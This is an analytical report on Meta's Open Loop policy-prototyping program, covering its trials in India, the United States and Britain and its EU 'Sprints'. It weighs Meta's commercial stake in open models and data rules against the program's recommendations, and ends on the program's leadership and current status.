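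The first chapter appeared in December 2022. *Learning From The Past* (Andrade, Anttila and colleagues, 2022) starts from the Collingridge dilemma, which Collingridge described in 1980. Lawmakers know too little about a new technology's effects to regulate it well, and by the time they know enough, it is so much a part of daily life that they can hardly change it. The paper uses the internet as its example, since few people foresaw how governments and others would use it to spread disinformation or restrict freedoms.

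Andrade and colleagues propose experimental governance instead of a single decision that comes either too early or too late. Developers make choices throughout the life of a technology, so lawmakers can adjust the rules along the way. This would also bring companies, officials and the public together, which they hope would restore some trust. Experimental governance eases the dilemma but doesn't remove it, because a company that has built a business on a provisional rule may resist changes to it.

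They divide earlier experiments into three families. Experimental lawmaking builds room for change into the law, but governments have been slow to adopt it and have often acted after the important innovations had happened. Experimental policymaking uses rigorous methods to test measures, but has rarely let the people affected work on them together. Experimental design, the family closest to policy prototyping, brings more people into the drafting. They fault it for never spreading from the policy labs to "the core of government".

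## India, the United States and Britain since 2023, and who runs the program now

### India: asking the people AI affects

Open Loop's first trial in India, from January to August 2023, was meant to show companies how to make AI "human-centered," which many guidelines call for without explaining how. Meta worked with ArtEZ University of the Arts, a Dutch art school, and The Dialogue, an Indian technology policy group, on a framework for stakeholder engagement, which means consulting the people an AI system affects while building and running it. Before designing its scoring software, for instance, a lender might ask loan applicants what they would want to know about a rejection.

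Twelve Indian companies that use AI tried the framework and commented on it, according to Open Loop's 2024 report, *Responsible AI Principles through Stakeholder Engagement*. Open Loop advises policymakers to issue voluntary guidance that covers the whole life of an AI system and fits with existing risk frameworks. It also recommends innovation funds and other rewards for companies that consult people early, and says governments should set an example in their own AI projects.

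Voluntary guidance can suit companies as different as a bank and a games company, but a company that expects complaints has the most reason not to consult people. Open Loop's summary doesn't cover whether any of the twelve changed a product after consulting people, or what those people thought of the exercise. Open Loop names no public body as a partner and no Indian guideline that adopted the framework.

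### The United States: NIST's guidance on generative AI

In November 2023 Open Loop started its first American program, with the consulting firm Accenture. The program tested whether companies could apply the AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI. The framework is voluntary guidance from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Forty companies took part in the first phase, from January to April 2024, according to Open Loop's *Generative AI Risk Management*. Across the program, participants ranged from startups to multinationals and, as in the AI Act trial, included firms that sell services for managing AI risk. The first phase covered red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, and ways to reduce the risks of synthetic content, such as fake videos. Both subjects were of particular interest to NIST. LGBT Tech, an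 advocacy group, sat on the program's panel of experts, according to Ithier's *LGBT Tech's Role in the Open Loop US Program* (2024).

Participants compared what they were already doing, mostly in discussions. The annex to Open Loop's later British report describes two online workshops with expert talks, group discussions and case studies, in a paragraph apparently left over from the American report. Such workshops can show current practice and where the guidance is unclear to companies, but not whether following the guidance makes an AI system safer.

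The companies then turned to NIST's draft Generative AI Profile, which adapts the framework to generative AI. In the November 2024 report, they asked NIST to define the roles of the companies that build, supply and use an AI system. They also wanted international standards flexible enough for each company to make decisions based on how it uses AI.

Companies in Europe had already complained about unclear roles in both the mock law and the AI Act. Three different texts have now drawn the same complaint, so the problem probably goes beyond one drafter's wording, although the same program asked the questions each time. Open Loop says the feedback can inform later versions of NIST's guidance, but its summary doesn't identify any passage that NIST changed because of it.

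### Britain: competition in foundation models

The British program, which began in September 2024, was about competition. In September 2023, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed principles for the market in foundation models, which are large AI systems that other companies adapt to many tasks. It published the final version in April 2024. The six principles are access (to data, computing power and other inputs), diversity of models, choice for customers, fair dealing, transparency and accountability. The CMA asks companies to "align" their practices with them.

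By the time the CMA finished the principles, it was worried about the market. "When we started this work, we were curious. Now, we have real concerns", its chief executive said in a speech quoted in the CMA's announcement. Meta, which was testing the principles, was also one of the companies the CMA was watching. The CMA had counted 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Nvidia, and planned to make more use of its merger powers, according to *CMA publishes update on its initial review into AI foundation models*, a briefing by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb.

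Fourteen organizations took part, including North Yorkshire Council and companies in banking, health and media. They answered a 20-question survey and gave hour-long interviews in September and October 2024, according to Open Loop's *Competition in AI Foundation Models and the CMA AI Principles* (2025). Accenture was again the research partner. CMA officials met the participants at a round table in London.

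None of the fourteen participants knew the principles well at the start, and five knew little or nothing about them. They found most of the principles clear but didn't know how to act on them. Only two thought a company could put "access" into practice, and only four thought the same of "fair dealing". Participants asked how much transparency or access would be enough, and some couldn't tell "diversity" from "choice". Participants were also unsure whether the CMA would use the principles in enforcement. Support for enforcement was strong, but many worried that the cost of compliance would burden small companies most.

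The access principle's low score may have as much to do with the participants as with the text, since most of them used or adapted other companies' models. The principle is largely about whether the firms that built the first successful models can keep newcomers from getting the data, computing power and money they need, and a council can do little about that. Participants asked which companies the principle was for.

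### Open models and Meta's interest in them

Meta's main AI model at the time was Llama, "in which core components are publicly released for others to use or modify", as Fortune (2025) put it. Several of Meta's rivals sold access to closed models instead. Meta therefore had a commercial interest in how regulators and customers saw open models, and the British survey asked participants to compare the two kinds:

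| Average score out of 5 | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and accountability | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Ease of development | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Diversity of models | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Security and data privacy | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Difficulty of staffing and integration | 3.2 | 2.9 |

Only one of the fourteen organizations that responded (7%) had experience with fully open models. Others may have used models that anyone can download but whose training data are secret, which the survey counted separately. Participants also disagreed about what "open" meant. The scores are therefore very few and mostly impressions.

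Open Loop nevertheless recommended that the CMA encourage the uptake of open models and that future laws support them. A good argument for this, independent of the survey, is that a company running a model on its own machines can keep sensitive data there and depends less on one supplier. The CMA had already acknowledged in its principles that open models can make it easier for newcomers to enter the market, but it credited open and closed models alike with advancing the technology. Participants pointed out that adapting an open model takes specialists, whom public bodies struggle to hire.

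The report also recommends that the CMA review partnerships faster and explain its concerns about them. These changes might help small companies, and they would also help the six large firms whose deals the CMA was counting.

On its page about the program, Open Loop says that competition keeps power from being "concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". Neither the page nor the report mentions Llama or the CMA's interest in Meta's deals. Meta's name is on both, but a reader who didn't know the market could mistake the advice on open models for the impartial view of British business.

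Open models have become a theme of the whole program. Open Loop's *Program Overview* lists the British, American and first Indian programs under the label "Open Source AI", although consulting the people a system affects has no obvious connection with open-source AI. Open models still matter to Meta's business. In August 2026 the company announced that it would focus on models with downloadable weights, the numbers a model learns in training, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

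It is hard to tell what the British report changed. Open Loop notes that many of its recommendations match the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, but the plan came out in January 2025, a month before the report. In March the CMA and the data protection regulator published a joint post, *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models* (Almond and Hayter, 2025), on how the law supports both open and closed models. Open Loop's participants had asked for clarity on how competition and data protection law fit together. But both regulators had already done extensive work on foundation models, so the timing alone doesn't show that Open Loop prompted the post.

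### India again: when are data anonymous?

In July 2025 Open Loop returned to India to study how companies anonymize data, a subject it had also covered in its trials in Brazil and Uruguay. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act governs how companies handle personal information, and the government had published draft rules for applying it. Open Loop planned to spend six months asking more than 50 companies which anonymization methods they use, what these cost and where they fall short, especially in generative AI. According to Open Loop, the aim was to work out what practical guidance on anonymization might accompany the Act and its rules.

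IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reported that India released the final rules in November 2025, probably while the program was still running. This limited how much the companies could contribute to the rules themselves, but guidance on anonymization could still follow.

Meta trains AI on large amounts of data, so it had a stake in which data the law covered. In April 2025 Sunil Abraham, one of its public policy directors in India, said he hoped an exemption for scraping publicly available personal data would help attract AI data centers, according to Pandey's *Meta Hopes India's DPDP Act and Copyright Provisions Can Attract AI Data Centres* (2025). A year later Meta objected to a plan to give companies 12 months to comply instead of 18, according to Rediff's *Meta Flags DPDP Compliance Timeline Concerns* (2026). Neither position is directly about anonymization.

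### Sprints: workshops instead of trials

Open Loop has also begun to hold "Sprints", workshops at which policymakers, companies, academics and civil society groups discuss a policy problem and suggest solutions. The first series was on open-source AI, and Open Loop announced that it would start in Brussels in September 2023 and continue around the world in 2024 and 2025. Participants get a briefing document beforehand, then listen to talks and work in small groups. They meet under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Open Loop then writes up the ideas in a policy brief.

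A later series was about simplifying the EU's digital rules. From June to September 2025, more than 120 business leaders, lawyers, AI developers and governance experts met in Copenhagen, Brussels, Munich, Paris, Warsaw and The Hague. They discussed how the AI Act, the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive (the EU's law on privacy in electronic communications) work together. Open Loop summed up the result as a three-layer "Regulatory Iceberg", with conflicts between laws as the visible part and, below them, a fragmented system of regulators and a culture that discourages innovation.

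On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to several of these laws in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Open Loop considered such steps "necessary but insufficient" and called for a "paradigm shift" from "zero-risk" enforcement to a culture in which regulators learn as they go.

Meta's own position is close to this. In its March 2026 response to a Commission consultation on the digital rules, Meta (2026) also called for a "paradigm shift", blamed a "risk-averse mindset" and warned that small adjustments would fail. It went further than the Sprints' published messages by asking the EU to stop making new digital laws until it has reviewed and reformed the old ones, and to give every digital regulator a binding duty to promote innovation and growth. Meta also has its own grievances, such as a delay of nearly 18 months in launching its AI assistant in the EU and limits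 on personalized advertising.

The resemblance does not prove that Meta steered the workshops. Many Europeans share these complaints, and Meta's submission cites a letter in which twenty EU governments asked for a review of all EU regulations. But Open Loop brought the experts together and wrote the summary. Because of the Chatham House Rule, outsiders cannot check how many of the experts favored a "paradigm shift" or whether anyone defended the existing rules. The Sprints are therefore weak evidence of what European experts generally think.

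At the Sprints on EU rules, people described problems they had already met and proposed remedies. They didn't try out a text on their own products, so workshops of this kind are consultations rather than tests in Open Loop's own sense. Such consultations can be useful, particularly for finding places where two laws conflict, and they take much less work than a trial, but officials already hold plenty of them.

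The change had begun earlier, as companies went from assessing their own products in the ADIA trial to mostly commenting on texts in the AI Act and British trials.

### What outsiders have written

Much of the outside comment on Open Loop comes from people who took part. Ithier called the American program "groundbreaking" and its report a "must-read". CeRAI's *Open Loop*, a page from an AI research center at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, describes the program in nearly the same words as Meta's staff. Independent assessments by academics, regulators or groups that monitor corporate lobbying are hard to find, which is a serious gap because Meta has so much at stake in the rules the program studies.

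Research on policy experiments offers some standards for judging Open Loop. Brennen and Perault (2024), in *Experimenting with experimentation*, define a policy experiment as a temporary, controlled field trial that produces evidence for later decisions. They list familiar weaknesses, including results with little relevance to real policy and too few companies willing to join. They also discuss regulatory capture, in which regulators who work closely with companies gradually come to favor them.

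Brennen and Perault propose that governments run short trials that test new rules and new products together. Companies would have to share data on their performance and the cost of compliance, and an audit committee would publish its findings. They still think regulators and companies should talk to each other, since regulators need to understand the technology.

Open Loop does less to guard against capture. Meta runs the program, and the closest its method comes to an audit is having policymakers in the consortium "vet outcomes". That safeguard only works if policymakers take part, and none were named as partners in the first Indian trial.

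### Leadership and present status

Andrade, who founded Open Loop, was Meta's Director of AI Policy in March 2023 but has since left the company, probably in 2023 or 2024. According to IE University, he stopped being director in 2023 and stopped leading Open Loop in 2024. Those dates are hard to reconcile unless he stayed on in another role or as an adviser. Católica Law's *Norberto de Andrade* lists his work at Meta among his past jobs. He now heads POLIPRO.AI Consulting, which advises governments and technology companies on AI policy.

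Laura Galindo was already leading the program before then. In her biography for the Rise of AI conference, she writes that she leads Open Loop and runs its programs in India, Brazil and Uruguay. All three were under way between January and April 2023, so she probably wrote it around that time. Andrade may have kept overall responsibility while she managed the trials. Galindo is a lawyer who previously spent three years at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), working with governments on their AI strategies.

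Antonella Zarra, who wrote about the AI Act with Andrade, "coordinates Open Loop", according to RegHorizon's *Antonella Zarra*. That profile is undated, but her publications with Andrade indicate that she was in the program from at least November 2022 to March 2023.

None of the three appears in the British report of February 2025. Taja Naidoo, Maartje Nugteren and Ali Shah wrote it, with a foreword by Chris Yiu, Meta's public policy director for Northern Europe. Open Loop's pages on the second Indian program and the Sprints don't name a head, so it is unclear who leads the program now. The program still has ties to the privacy side of the company, where Andrade started. In Meta's *Privacy progress*, the Privacy and Data Policy team lists Open Loop among the initiatives it supported in 2024.

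It is also uncertain whether Open Loop is still active in late 2026. Its last known activity was in November 2025, when it presented the results of the EU Sprints after the Commission had published the Digital Omnibus. The second Indian program would have ended around January 2026 if it kept to its six months. Open Loop promised a report on that program for early 2026, but there is no sign of it. The reports on Singapore and Mexico were also slow to appear, so a late report doesn't mean that Meta has closed Open Loop.
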